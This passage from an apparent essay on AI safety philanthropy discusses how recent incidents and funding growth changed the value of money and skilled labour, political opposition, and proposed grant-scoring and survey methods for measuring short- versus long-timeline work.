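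The incidents' effect on donations is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August, a month after the break-in. But it had spent the spring making its process faster, had planned for about $1 billion since at least May, and didn't list the incident among its reasons. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving across all causes had already risen by more than 50% in 2025, and that donors other than its main funders gave over $200 million through it, more than double the year before. The incidents may have made its trustees and partners more comfortable with large sums, but most of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

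The growth in funding alone weakens one argument for focusing on early scenarios. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent by the deadline. If funders had kept giving $541 million a year, they would have spent about $1.6 billion from 2026 to 2028. At this year's expected rate, they will spend about $5.3 billion. Ignoring money spent before 2026, an extra dollar aimed at 2029 is now worth about a third of what it would have been. The fall would be smaller if we counted earlier spending or if the total problem were bigger, but a small donor who decided in 2024 that short timelines were badly underfunded has reason to check whether that is still true.

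The supply of skilled labour has grown far more slowly than the supply of money. If McAleese's total rose by 20% to 40% in the year after his count, 1,300 to 1,550 people now work in the field. They have more than three times as much philanthropic money to use as in 2025. An engineer who could start this winter is at least as valuable as she was a year ago. The extra money therefore gives donors more reason to fund projects that produce skilled people, including slow projects, and gives people who are already skilled more reason to work on urgent problems.

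Attention has also brought opposition. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Leading the Future, a rival group that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million on the year's elections. A campaign can gain many more supporters and still become less likely to succeed if its opponents grow faster, so counting only the safety side's people and money overstates how much easier its work became in 2026.

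### How to measure the mix

A proper measurement would start with each project's purpose and when its benefits would arrive. The grants are an easy place to begin. The bulletin's count for 2025 is 576 published grants, with 226 from Coefficient Giving, 89 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 234 from Manifund and 27 from Schmidt Sciences. Two people spending ten minutes each on every grant would need about 190 hours in total, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. They would have to weight the results by money, because Manifund's 234 grants came to about $6 million while Coefficient Giving's came to about $400 million. Coefficient Giving would also have to show the reviewers its unpublished grants or sort them itself.

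For each grant, the reviewers could estimate how much of its value would remain if transformative AI arrived in 2029, 2033 or 2041. A project to secure a company's models might score 100%, 60% and 20%, and a doctoral programme 10%, 60% and 100%. Scoring several dates avoids forcing flexible work into one category, and would also show which projects do poorly on every date, which a simple split into short and long would hide. Having two reviewers matters because each will have their own views about timelines. If they often disagree, a single percentage would overstate how certain the balance between short- and long-timeline work is.

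Grant data leave out people who work for companies and governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for 135 of the people on McAleese's lists, about one in eight. Surveyors would have to find academics who do safety research without calling it that, and ask larger institutes what fraction of their staff work on it. They could then ask each person whether she would change her work if she knew that transformative AI wouldn't arrive before 2040. Anyone who would keep doing the same work isn't betting on short timelines, whatever she studies.

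The survey should record how experienced respondents are, since the balance among senior researchers may differ sharply from the balance among newcomers. It should also separate people who joined in the past year from everyone else. If 60% of the whole field but 85% of new recruits are preparing for AI to arrive early, the balance is shifting quickly and a funder should act on the 85% figure. Repeating the survey each year would show whether a scare about short timelines changes people's work or only their stated views.

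To find out how events affect the movement, organisers would need monthly figures for applications, strong applications, small donations and paying members of campaign groups such as PauseAI, starting well before the next incident. They would also need to follow up with newcomers a year later. Suppose 1,000 extra people apply after an incident, 100 find work in the field and 80 of those leave within a year. Despite the surge in applications, the incident would have helped a little if timelines are short and hardly at all if they are long.
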